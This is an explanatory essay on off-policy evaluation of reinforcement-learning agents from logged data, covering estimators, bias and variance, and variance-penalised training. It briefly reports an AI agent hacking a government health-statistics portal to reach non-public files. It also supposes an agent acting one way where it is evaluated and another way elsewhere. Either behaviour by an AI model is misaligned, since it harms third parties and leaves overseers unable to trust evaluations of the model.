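# Should agents be trained to be cheaply and accurately evaluable from logged data?

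## What it means to evaluate an agent from logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well one decision rule would perform from records of decisions made by a different rule. Hospitals, streaming services and schools have many such records, and they often want to know how well a new rule would work before they use it. Some rules are much easier to evaluate this way than others. A developer might therefore train an AI agent so that other people can estimate its performance cheaply and accurately from logs, though this might make the agent perform somewhat worse.

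Intensive care offers an example. Doctors treat septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, with the drug norepinephrine. They sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody has settled when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. For each hour of a patient's stay, the rule uses the patient's measurements to decide whether to start vasopressin.

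The rule had never been used to treat a patient, so the team estimated its effect from old records. At 227 other hospitals, doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of 10,217 patients, and the rule would have recommended it for 87%. The team gave more weight to cases in which doctors had acted much as the rule would recommend. They estimated that following the rule would lead to outcomes 31 units better on the study's scale than the doctors' decisions did, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among 628 Californian patients, the estimate was 15 and the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could be much worse than the doctors' decisions.

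### The vocabulary

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A *policy* is the rule, often randomised, that an agent uses to choose actions in each situation. The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode, which here is one patient's stay up to a limit of 120 hours. Many studies, including this one, give later rewards slightly less weight. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the patients who might arrive and all the chance events that might affect the result.

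How meaningful a policy's value is depends on how the reward is defined. The reward in the vasopressin study combined survival with blood pressure, blood lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses the study as its worked example, points out that a death subtracted 20 units while a reduction in norepinephrine added one. Such small rewards can add up hour after hour until they outweigh the penalty for dying.

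The *logging policy* is the policy whose decisions produced the logged data, here the treatment habits of doctors at several hundred hospitals. The *target policy* is the policy whose value an analyst wants to estimate, here the learned rule. The *propensity* of a logged action is the probability with which the logging policy chose it. A streaming service that picks recommendations by a random draw can record this probability exactly. Doctors don't record it, so the analyst has to infer it from how they treated similar patients.

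In *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) give three conditions under which logs determine the value of a policy that never ran. Every action the target policy may take must have had some chance of appearing in the logs, which is called *overlap*. The outcome of a case must depend on the action in that case and not on what happened in others. And no unrecorded factor may have influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A service that randomises its own recommendations meets this last condition by design, but a hospital usually can't be sure that its records do. Murray and colleagues note that the vasopressin records lacked the antibiotics given and whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control, and either could affect both treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would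 need to shift both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule by more than 45% to explain away their mortality finding. That gives the finding some protection, but not much, and they say that bedside use would require randomised trials.

### Why not simply run the agent?

The obvious way to learn a policy's value is to run it many times and average the returns, but in intensive care each run means treating a patient. Uehara and colleagues describe experiments in medicine, education, robotics and similar fields as potentially "expensive, risky, and/or unethical". *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses old records to derive rules for choosing students' questions, with the stated aim of avoiding live experiments on people. The harm is milder for a streaming service. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas,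 Persson and Provost (2026) mention users who sit through poor recommendations and improvements that are delayed until the test is over.

An agent with internet access can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The incident is a good reason to be cautious about live runs, but a weaker reason to use off-policy evaluation, which can replace a live trial only when the logs already contain similar behavior. If no earlier agent had attempted anything like this hack, older logs would contain no outcome from which to estimate the damage.

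### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Logs are a sample. Had other patients arrived, or had the doctors' choices fallen out differently, the same method would have produced a different number. So imagine collecting the logs afresh many times and computing the estimate each time. The *bias* is the gap between the average of these estimates and the true value. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it splits exactly into the other two:

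mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose two methods estimate the value of a policy whose true value is 10. Method A gives 4 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average estimate is 10, so its bias is 0, and its variance and mean squared error are both 36. Method B gives 12 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average estimate is 13, so its bias is 3, its variance is 1, and its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. Although Method B always overestimates the policy's value, its estimates are always closer to the true value than Method A's.

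More data changes the ranking. Variance typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but this kind of bias doesn't shrink. With four times the logs, A's error falls to 9 and B's to 9.25. With a hundred times the logs, they fall to 0.36 and 9.01. Choosing between real estimators involves much the same tradeoff. Importance-sampling estimates, which reweight the logged returns, tend to resemble A, and model-based estimates, which rely on a learned prediction of outcomes, tend to resemble B.

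An estimate with a small error can also be uninformative. Douglas and colleagues describe logs that contain only actions the target policy would never take. The importance-sampling estimate is then zero however users responded, so its variance is also zero. If the true value is low, say because only 2% of users accept a recommendation, the estimate is off by only 0.02. It may well have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased but noisy estimate, even though it contains no information about the policy. Anyone who plans to reward an agent for low estimation error has to account for solutions like this.

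### Evaluability is relative

*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) defines a policy's *evaluability* by how accurately a stated method estimates its value. The measure is the average of (V(s) − V̂(s))² over starting situations, where V(s) is the policy's true value from situation s and V̂(s) is the method's estimate from a given dataset. The smaller this average, the more evaluable the policy. Because the estimate depends on both the method and the data, a policy is evaluable only relative to a particular method and dataset.

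The logging policy can greatly affect how much data an evaluation needs. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the ten best. With the same estimator, it took 100,000 observations from a logging policy that picked items uniformly at random to match the accuracy of 1,000 observations from one that concentrated on the ten items that looked best beforehand.

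The same logs can evaluate some policies more accurately than others. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) points out that one set of logs can evaluate many policies at once, but that the guarantees for each policy depend on how far its behaviour overlaps with the data. In the study of students' questions, when the target policy differed greatly from the logged one, estimators began to disagree and the *effective sample size* fell (the number of fresh runs of the target policy that would be about as informative as the weighted logs). The vasopressin rule also differed greatly from its logs. Even among the 2,362 patients whom doctors gave vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, the doctors and the rule agreed on the hour in only 14% of cases.

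How hard a policy is to evaluate also depends on the estimator. Uehara and colleagues explain that importance sampling is unbiased when the propensities are known, but can have a far larger variance than a model-based estimate if the target policy differs much from the logging policy. A model can generalize to actions that are rare in the logs, but it is biased if it has the wrong form. An unusual policy that is hard to evaluate by importance sampling may therefore be easy to evaluate with a model that is accurate for that policy.

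The definition is hard to apply in practice because it refers to the true value. In a simulator, a researcher can find that value by brute force. In a hospital, nobody knows it, and the analyst usually has a confidence interval instead. Because the interval mainly reflects variance, it can be narrow but centred on the wrong number.

### Two aims under one name

People who want agents to be "easy to evaluate" may want either a policy whose value can be estimated from existing logs or an agent whose own logs, once it is running, let people evaluate different policies. Deshmukh and colleagues describe these problems as converses. They look for a policy that can be evaluated accurately from given data, whereas in 2017 Josiah Hanna and colleagues fixed the target policy and looked for the best policy for gathering data.

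Making an agent easy to evaluate from existing logs can conflict with making its own logs useful for evaluating other policies. Consider a streaming service's agent that always recommends the item that appears most often in the old logs for that type of user. Its value is easy to estimate, but its own logs will contain only one item per type of user, so they will be useless for judging any policy that recommends something else. An agent that draws uniformly from all 10,000 items produces logs that cover every policy the firm might later propose. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform choice gives the lowest worst-case error when the firm knows neither the future target policy nor the rewards. But this agent mostly recommends things users don't want, and logs concentrated on popular items would be a poor guide to how badly it would perform.

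Most work on gathering data seeks a compromise between exploration and reward. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) designs logging policies that explore while keeping their reward competitive with that of the policy already in production. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) does the same for the narrower task of comparing a new policy with a baseline.

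Both aims differ from steady returns, which a separate line of research pursues by training agents to avoid volatile outcomes. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, maximises expected return minus a multiple of its variance, and cut the standard deviation of returns by 63% in a case study of superconductor manufacturing. A manufacturer wants this regardless of how the agent is evaluated, because consistent product is worth money. But this is variance across episodes, while the variance of an estimate is across the datasets that might have been collected.

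How much a policy's returns vary does not determine how accurately logged data can be used to estimate their average. Suppose a policy earns 0 or 100 on the toss of a fair coin, and the logs contain 10,000 of its own episodes. Its returns have a standard deviation of 50, but their average will typically miss the true value by only about 0.5. Another policy might earn exactly 5 every time by taking an action that never appears in the logs. Its returns have no variance, but the logs contain no evidence about them.

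The training procedure of Deshmukh and colleagues penalises the squared gap between the estimate and the return of a single run, because the true value is unavailable. On average, this squared gap equals the estimate's squared error plus the variance of the return, so the penalty favours steady returns as well as accurate estimates.

### The question

Because the estimation error depends partly on the policy, a developer can train the agent to reduce it by subtracting a penalty for the error from the expected return that the agent would otherwise maximise. Whether this is a good idea depends first on how much return the agent gives up for a given gain in accuracy. The vasopressin team, for example, could have preferred a rule that departed from the doctors' decisions only where the records held plenty of patients treated either way. The interval around the rule's estimated value would probably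 have been narrower. But if early vasopressin saves lives in situations where doctors seldom give it, such a rule would have failed to save those patients.

Accuracy also depends on who is evaluating the agent. A developer who chooses both the estimator and the data can make the error small for that pair. An *auditor*, a party other than the developer who must judge the agent's performance or safety, may have different logs, prefer a different estimator, or have reason to distrust the developer's, so the auditor's estimate may not improve as well.

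If the estimator and the data are fixed, an agent can only become easier to evaluate by acting differently. It might become more predictable in ways that people would welcome. It might stick to what is most common in the logs and give up useful actions only because they are rare. Or it might learn to act one way in the situations used to compute the estimate and another way everywhere else.

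## Why some policies are harder to estimate than others

The changes in behaviour that make an agent easier to evaluate depend on how the estimator calculates a number from the logs. The formulas show which policies each estimator evaluates poorly.

### Reweighting the logs

Write b(a|s) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the same probability under the target policy. An episode τ is a sequence of situations and actions, and the logging policy produces it with probability

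P_b(τ) = p(s₁) · b(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · b(a₂|s₂) · …

The p terms describe the environment, such as how a patient responds to a drug. The target policy would produce the same episode with a probability P_π(τ) that has π in place of b and the same p terms. When we divide one by the other, the p terms cancel, which leaves the importance weight of an episode with H steps:

w(τ) = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/b(a_H|s_H)

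An analyst who knows the propensities can therefore compute the weight without knowing anything about how the environment works. The importance-sampling estimate from N logged episodes with returns G is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) · G(τᵢ)

To see that it is unbiased, average w·G over all the episodes that the logging policy might have produced:

Σ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ)/P_b(τ)] · G(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · G(τ) = V(π)

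The first sum covers only episodes that the logging policy can produce, so the result holds only if there is overlap. Suppose 10% of the target policy's episodes would involve something that never appears in the logs, and each of these episodes would return −50. The estimate omits them, so it is 5 too high on average, however many logs there are.

Even with overlap, an unbiased estimate can be far off in any one dataset, and how far depends mostly on the weights. Their average is 1, as one can check by setting every return to 1 in the sum above. Their average square is

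d₂ = Σ P_b(τ) · w(τ)² = Σ P_π(τ)²/P_b(τ)

This quantity is the exponentiated Rényi divergence of order 2, written d₂, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It equals 1 when the policies behave identically and has no upper limit. Because the weights average 1, their variance is d₂ − 1. In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) give the effective sample size of N logged runs as N/d₂. They also prove that if no return exceeds M in absolute value, the variance of the estimate is at most M²·d₂/N, the same bound that N/d₂ fresh runs of the target policy would give.

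The effective sample size does not depend on the returns, so it is only a rough guide to the error of a particular estimate. It can also fall to zero, because d₂ can be infinite. Suppose both policies draw a continuous action, such as a steering angle, from normal distributions with the same mean. Then d₂ is infinite if the target policy's variance is at least twice the logging policy's.

### How long episodes use up the data

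Suppose the target policy is deterministic, and that at every step the logging policy takes the target policy's action with probability 0.8. This looks like close agreement. But over 20 steps, a logged episode matches the target policy throughout with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Each matching episode gets a weight of 1.25²⁰, about 87, and every other episode gets a weight of zero. So

d₂ = 0.8²⁰ × (1.25²⁰)² = 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87

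and 10,000 logs are worth about 115 fresh runs. In this example the effective sample size is simply the number of logged episodes that we should expect to match. The other 9,885 or so add nothing to the estimate.

Over 50 steps, d₂ is about 70,000 and the same 10,000 logs are equivalent to 0.14 of a run. About 87% of such datasets contain no matching episode, so the estimate is exactly zero. Most of the others contain one, which makes the estimate about seven times that episode's return. The estimate is still unbiased, because the zeros and the overestimates average out to the true value.

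Modest changes to either policy can greatly increase how much the logs are worth. If the logging policy took the target policy's actions with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the 10,000 logs of 50 steps would be worth about 770 fresh runs. Making the target policy less deterministic would also help. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions at each step with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the target policy takes the more common one 90% of the time instead of always. Each step then multiplies d₂ by 0.9²/0.8 + 0.1²/0.2 = 1.0625 instead of 1.25, and the logs are worth about 480 runs. This calculation doesn't measure how taking the other action one time in ten would affect the agent's performance.

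Experiments also suggest that differences between the policies can matter more than episode length. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, started with short episodes and similar policies. Lengthening the episodes made accuracy about ten times worse. When they instead made the policies differ more at each step, by enough to give the same worst-case weight, accuracy became about a hundred times worse.

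### Making the weights less extreme

The plain estimate multiplies every reward by the weight of the whole episode. This is wasteful, because an action at step 10 can't affect a reward at step 3. The *per-decision* estimate multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · w₁:ₜ · rₜ

Here w₁:ₜ is the product of the first t ratios and γ is the discount, a number no greater than 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The later ratios, which w₁:ₜ leaves out, average 1 whatever happened earlier, so the estimate remains unbiased, and it usually has a lower variance.

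The *self-normalised* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V̂ = Σ w(τᵢ)·G(τᵢ) / Σ w(τᵢ)

This estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it can't fall outside their range. It has some bias, but the bias shrinks toward zero as the logs grow.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with a log of twelve four-step episodes, in which the logging policy chose with equal probability whether to replace an engine at each step. The target policy is deterministic, and only one episode matches it at every step. That episode has a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and a return of 2.224, so the plain estimate is 16 × 2.224/12 = 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05. The self-normalised estimate is 2.22, the return of the one matching episode. The per-decision estimate, which also uses episodes that matched for only the first step or two, is 1.84.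 When the episodes had ten steps, 21 of 40 simulated logs contained no match, so the self-normalised estimate was zero divided by zero.

The two improvements can be combined. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) tested estimators on 50 episodes from a simulator of HIV treatment. The typical error of plain importance sampling was 95% of the true value. Per-decision weights cut it to 27%, and also self-normalising them cut it to 15%. An ordinary learned model had an error of 7%.

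Both improvements still multiply many ratios together. If the recorded situation contains everything that affects what happens next, the analyst can ignore how the episode got there. The analyst can then weight each situation by how much more or less often the target policy would visit it than the policy that produced the data, and weight the single action taken there. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) develops this method. In a simulation of a home-visiting programme for families, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates that over 64 steps the weights of whole episodes have a variance of 5.8 billion, while the weights of situations have a variance of about 6. But the analyst has to estimate how often the target policy would visit each situation, and the method can be badly wrong if the records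 leave out something important.

A cruder remedy is to shrink the ratios by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1, as Tomczak, Kim and colleagues (2019) do in *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling*. Lower powers reduce variance but increase bias.

### Predicting instead of reweighting

Model-based estimates avoid these products by predicting what the target policy would earn. One common method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, learns a function Q(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy afterwards. It starts with a function Q₀ that is zero everywhere. In each round, it takes every logged step, with its reward r and next situation s′, and fits a new function Qₖ(s,a) to the quantity

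r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) · Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. After one round the function predicts the next reward, after two rounds the next two rewards, and so on. The estimate is the average of the final function over starting situations and the target policy's first actions. The method never uses the propensities, which is convenient when nobody recorded them.

The estimate is most vulnerable to errors in Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′). The target policy may favour an action that the logs rarely contain in situation s′, so the fitted function must extrapolate from other cases. If it extrapolates badly, the next round is fitted to targets that include the error. New logs from the same logging policy would also contain few examples of that action in s′, and would probably lead to much the same error. The error is therefore mostly bias, and a wrong estimate can look stable across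 sets of logs.

The other common method is to learn a simulator from the logs and run the target policy in it. Small errors accumulate over the episode. If the simulated patient has a 1% chance at each step of changing in a way no real patient would, about 39% of simulated episodes will contain at least one such change after 50 steps. Voloshin and colleagues found that simulators worked well in small environments with plenty of data but were often among the worst model-based methods in complex ones. They suggest that small errors are easier to make when predicting the next situation than when predicting total reward directly.

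It is also hard to find out how wrong a model-based estimate is. One normally tests a prediction on data the model hasn't seen. But held-out logs were collected under the logging policy, so they don't show what would happen if the target policy took over, which is what Q predicts. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why the obvious substitute fails. For the correct Q, Q(s,a) equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, so the substitute is to choose the function with the smallest squared gap between the two sides.

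An episode might lead with equal probability to a good situation, where the reward is 100, or a bad one, where it is 0. The correct values are 50 at the start, then 100 or 0. The squared gap is 2,500 at the first step, because the random outcome always moves the value by 50, and zero at the second. A function that values the good situation at 75 and the bad one at 25 has a squared gap of 625 at each step, for a total of 1,250. It seems twice as good as the correct function, even though it is wrong about both situations.

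Van der Laan and colleagues multiply each candidate's gaps by its differences from the rival candidates instead of squaring the gaps. They then check whether the products average to about zero, as they should for the correct function. Their guarantees are relative to the best candidate, so if all the fitted functions extrapolate badly in the same region, the procedure will still choose one of them.

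### Using the weights only on the model's errors

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the logs to correct it. With a single decision per episode, it is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ { V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ · [rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)] }

where Q̂ is the learned function and V̂(s) is its average over the actions that the target policy would take in situation s. With many steps, each correction uses the ratios up to that step:

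V̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ { V̂(s₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · w₁:ₜ · [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)] }

The doubly robust estimate uses the same extreme weights, but they multiply only the model's errors. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the logging policy took 1% of the time, so the weight is 100 whenever the action appears. Suppose the action always yields a reward of 50 and there are 10,000 logs. The plain importance-sampling estimate typically misses by about 5. If a model predicts a reward of 48, the doubly robust estimate starts from 48, adds a correction that averages 2, and typically misses by only 0.2.

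No model can remove the natural variation in outcomes. If the action has an average outcome of 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the doubly robust estimate is typically off by 2 even when the model is perfect. If the logging policy had always taken that action, the typical error would be only 0.2. So even with this method, it is hard to evaluate a policy that takes actions that are rare in the logs and have unpredictable results.

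A doubly robust estimate approaches the true value as data grows if either the model or the propensities are right, but it can be imprecise when data is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares the two cases in a home-visiting simulation, using logs of 500 episodes with 16 steps each. When the model was wrong and the propensities were right, the root mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 0.76 when both were right. When the model was right and the propensities were wrong, the bias was too small to detect, but the error was 6.4. The wrong model used alone was biased, but its error was only 0.41, lower at this sample size than that of the doubly robust estimate with both the model and the propensities right.

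*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) improves the doubly robust method by choosing the model that minimises the variance of the final estimate. Ordinary regression prioritises accuracy where logged data are plentiful, which is where the correction depends least on the model. For a deterministic target policy and a single decision, a squared error in the model adds to the variance in proportion to (1 − b)/b, where b is the probability that the logging policy took the target policy's action. The factor is about 0.1 when b is 0.9 and 99 when b is 0.01, so the fit gives most weight to actions that the target policy would take but the logging policy rarely took. The method leaves the policy unchanged, but one could also penalise the policy for the variance of its estimate.

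### Why a small variance can be misleading

Analysts usually report an importance-sampling estimate with its sample variance, which may be small only because the dataset contains none of the rare episodes with huge weights. In the 50-step example above, 87% of datasets contain no matching episode, so every term in the average is zero and the sample variance is zero as well. In the home-visiting simulation, the exact variance of the weights rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64, but an estimate of that variance from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32.

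Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a small sample variance does not, in general, show that an estimate is accurate. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the sample variance will probably have dropped below it, however different the two distributions are. But the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows without limit as the distributions differ more. Their bound on the first sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem only establishes that the variance test is unsound in principle. In a more practical example, they use sequences of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, but a comparison with the known answer showed that the estimate was less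 accurate than this suggested.

They also show that, under fairly general conditions, roughly exp(D) samples are enough, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over episodes that the *target* policy would produce. In the 20-step example all such episodes have the same weight, so exp(D) is 87, the same as d₂. Usually exp(D) is smaller, because a few enormous weights affect the average square much more than the average logarithm. For the two coins, d₂ is about 2.8 million and exp(D) is about 3,700, though random variation in the weights blurs this threshold by a factor of about 50 in either direction. Variance can therefore overstate the number of samples needed when it is calculated exactly, and understate it when the variance is estimated from the sample.

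Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact version of this condition for estimating the probability of an event. The estimate becomes accurate in relative terms if and only if, in almost all episodes where the target policy brings the event about, the episode's weight divided by the event's probability is small compared with the number of logs. If the 20-step policy causes a serious failure in one episode out of 1,000, this ratio is 87 × 1,000 = 87,000. 10,000 logs are then far too few to estimate the failure rate, although they give a usable estimate of the average return if returns don't vary too much.

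Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the sum of all the weights. If this share averages below 1% across repeated samples, the sample is probably large enough. They also describe a case in which their test fails. Suppose a million outcomes are equally likely under the logging policy, and the target policy produces one of them half of the time. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss that outcome, so all the weights in the sample will be 0.5 and the largest will be one ten-thousandth of the total. The usual formula for estimating effective sample size from the weights, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 10,000, but the true figure is 0.04.

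An analyst who knows the propensities could notice that these weights average 0.5, when they should average 1. But if the target policy produces the missing outcome only 1% of the time, the weights average 0.99, which is too close to 1 to raise concern. If that outcome is a disaster that returns −10,000, the estimate is still about 100 too high.

### What comparisons of the estimators find

Voloshin and colleagues ran 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found no clear winner. Among the pure importance-sampling methods, the per-decision, self-normalised version did best. Fitted Q-evaluation did best among the model-based methods when data were limited. Simple model-based estimates sometimes beat doubly robust methods when episodes were long, outcomes were random or the propensities had to be estimated, although researchers often assume that doubly robust methods are better. The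 most reliable of the estimators they recommend, a blend of a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. In the hardest environment, a racing game with 1,000 steps, no model-based method convincingly beat the average return in the logs, which doesn't depend on the target policy.

The ranking also depends on the task in newer comparisons. In *STITCH-OPE*, Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025) tested their own method and five standard ones on five simulated control tasks. Among the standard methods, a learned simulator was the most accurate on two tasks and the doubly robust estimate on two others. On the fifth, the most accurate was an estimate based on how often the target policy visits each situation. Their method also learns to simulate episodes, but it generates them in short segments and joins these, so errors have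 less chance to accumulate. It was the most accurate of all the methods on four of the five tasks.

They also varied episode length on one task, which involves a simulated hopping robot. The table gives the logarithm of the root mean squared error, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −3.82 | −2.04 | −1.19 | −0.81 |
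| Fitted Q-evaluation | −2.23 | −1.36 | −0.99 | −0.69 |
| Doubly robust | −3.49 | −2.45 | −1.65 | −1.14 |
| Learned simulator | −3.66 | −2.98 | −2.17 | −1.24 |
| STITCH-OPE | −4.34 | −3.19 | −2.65 | −1.61 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate standard method at 128 steps, but the doubly robust estimate and the simulator were both more accurate at 256. Every method, including the new one, became much less accurate as episodes grew longer.

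An estimator can also rank policies well even if it measures their values poorly. On a pendulum-balancing task, fitted Q-evaluation and the estimator based on visits to each situation had the same average error. But fitted Q-evaluation's rankings of ten policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the true rankings, while the other method's had a correlation of −0.40. A developer who only wants to choose the best of ten agents could use fitted Q-evaluation, although its estimates would poorly predict how well the chosen agent will perform.

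## Training with a penalty on estimation variance

A developer who has only logs could train an agent by searching for the policy with the highest importance-sampling estimate, but this search tends to pick policies whose estimates are too high. Since 2015, researchers have addressed this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. The penalty makes the chosen policy easier to evaluate, but researchers introduced it mainly to improve the policy's performance.

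### Why the highest estimate is misleading

Suppose a service chooses between actions A and B for each user. Its logging policy chose A 90% of the time and B 10%. A succeeds in 50% of cases and B in 60%, but the developer doesn't know this. Let q be the probability that the target policy chooses B. The target policy's true value is then 0.5 + 0.1q, which is highest at q = 1.

Each logged success with A has a weight of (1 − q)/0.9 and each logged success with B has a weight of q/0.1. The estimate is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1. With 100 logs, the developer sees only about ten cases of B, and A looks better by chance in about 36% of datasets. The highest estimate averages about 0.66, more than any policy can achieve, while the true value of the chosen policy averages about 0.56.

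Both estimates are unbiased, but the developer is more likely to choose a policy when its estimate happens to be too high. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, link this to the "optimizer's curse", in which the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated. They also point out that even for a policy fixed in advance, the true value falls short of the estimate about half the time when there are many logs. So the estimate would be a poor guarantee even without the search.

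The problem gets worse when the search covers more policies. As Metelli and colleagues explain, if the policy is flexible enough, maximizing the estimate will put as much probability as possible on the logged episode with the highest return. In the earlier example of 50-step episodes, a policy that reproduced one logged episode got an estimate of about seven times that episode's return. A search for the highest estimate would favor such policies.

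### Subtracting the standard error

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed choosing the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − λ · √(Var(π)/N)

Here V̂ is the importance-sampling estimate with capped weights, and Var is the sample variance of the weighted rewards. The square root is therefore the standard error of the estimate. The developer chooses λ, and setting it to zero restores the original search. The developer also scales rewards between 0 and 1, because otherwise a policy may score best by avoiding the logged actions.

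They justify the penalty with a theorem. With high probability, the true value of every policy considered is at least its estimated value, minus a multiple of the estimate's standard error, minus a smaller term. The bound holds for all the policies at once, so it holds for whichever one the search picks. The multiple grows with the variety of policies considered. In their experiments, though, they chose λ by testing several values on held-out logs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the results.

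The logs for these experiments came from four labelled datasets. A logging policy trained on 5% of the data guessed the set of labels for each item, and the log recorded only how many labels were wrong. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per item on new data. The last column is for a model trained on all the correct labels.

| Dataset | Logging policy | No penalty | Variance penalty | Correct labels |
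|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

The penalty reduced errors on all four datasets, by amounts ranging from 0.3% on LYRL to 22% on TMC. These figures measure how well the policies performed, not how accurately the logs predicted their performance.

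The method needs some randomness in the logs. When Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy almost deterministic, the trained policy did no better than the logging policy's most probable choices. This is reasonable, since such logs contain almost no evidence about other choices.

Faury and colleagues give another interpretation of the penalty, in which an opponent reweights the logged cases to make the policy look as bad as possible but can only move a limited distance from equal weights. If the distance is measured by chi-square divergence and the limit is small enough, the lowest average the opponent can produce is exactly the estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A policy that relies on a few heavily weighted successes would score much lower if the opponent reduced their weight. Faury and colleagues also tried limiting the opponent by Kullback–Leibler divergence,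 and this version did better than existing methods on four benchmarks.

Calculating the sample variance requires a pass through all the data, which scales badly (*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, 2025). It takes less computation to penalise the learned policy's distance from the logging policy instead. In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) penalise the squared distance between the two policies' parameters. They found this competitive with the variance penalty and better on some problems.

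The right measure of distance depends on the task. A search engine can arrange ten results in 3.6 million ways, so the probability of any one ranking is tiny and its weight can be huge. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) instead compares how much attention each document would receive. Two rankings that place most documents differently can still be close by this measure. The method avoided the poor results that other methods had with little data, and it still performed well once data were plentiful.

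### How the amount of data determines the cost

The two-action example shows how much return such a penalty costs. A logged success with A has a probability of 0.45 and a weight of (1 − q)/0.9. A logged success with B has a probability of 0.06 and a weight of 10q. The variance of a single weighted reward is the average square minus the squared average:

0.5(1 − q)²/0.9 + 6q² − (0.5 + 0.1q)²

This is lowest at a q of about 0.09, close to the logging policy's 0.1, and rises to 5.64 at q = 1. The table shows the q that maximises the true value minus two standard errors. A real developer would have to estimate both, so the results would vary between datasets.

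| Logs | Best q | True value | Standard error | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.513 | 0.051 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.024 | 0 |

With 100 logs, the penalised policy gives up almost all of the possible improvement, but with 10,000 it gives up none, because the standard error shrinks as logs accumulate while B's advantage stays at 0.1. From about 2,500 logs onwards, the penalised policy chooses B every time. The return lost to a variance penalty therefore depends on how much data there is.

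More data doesn't always make the chosen policy's estimate more accurate. The standard error is slightly higher with 10,000 logs than with 1,000, because the policy chosen with 10,000 is much further from the logging policy.

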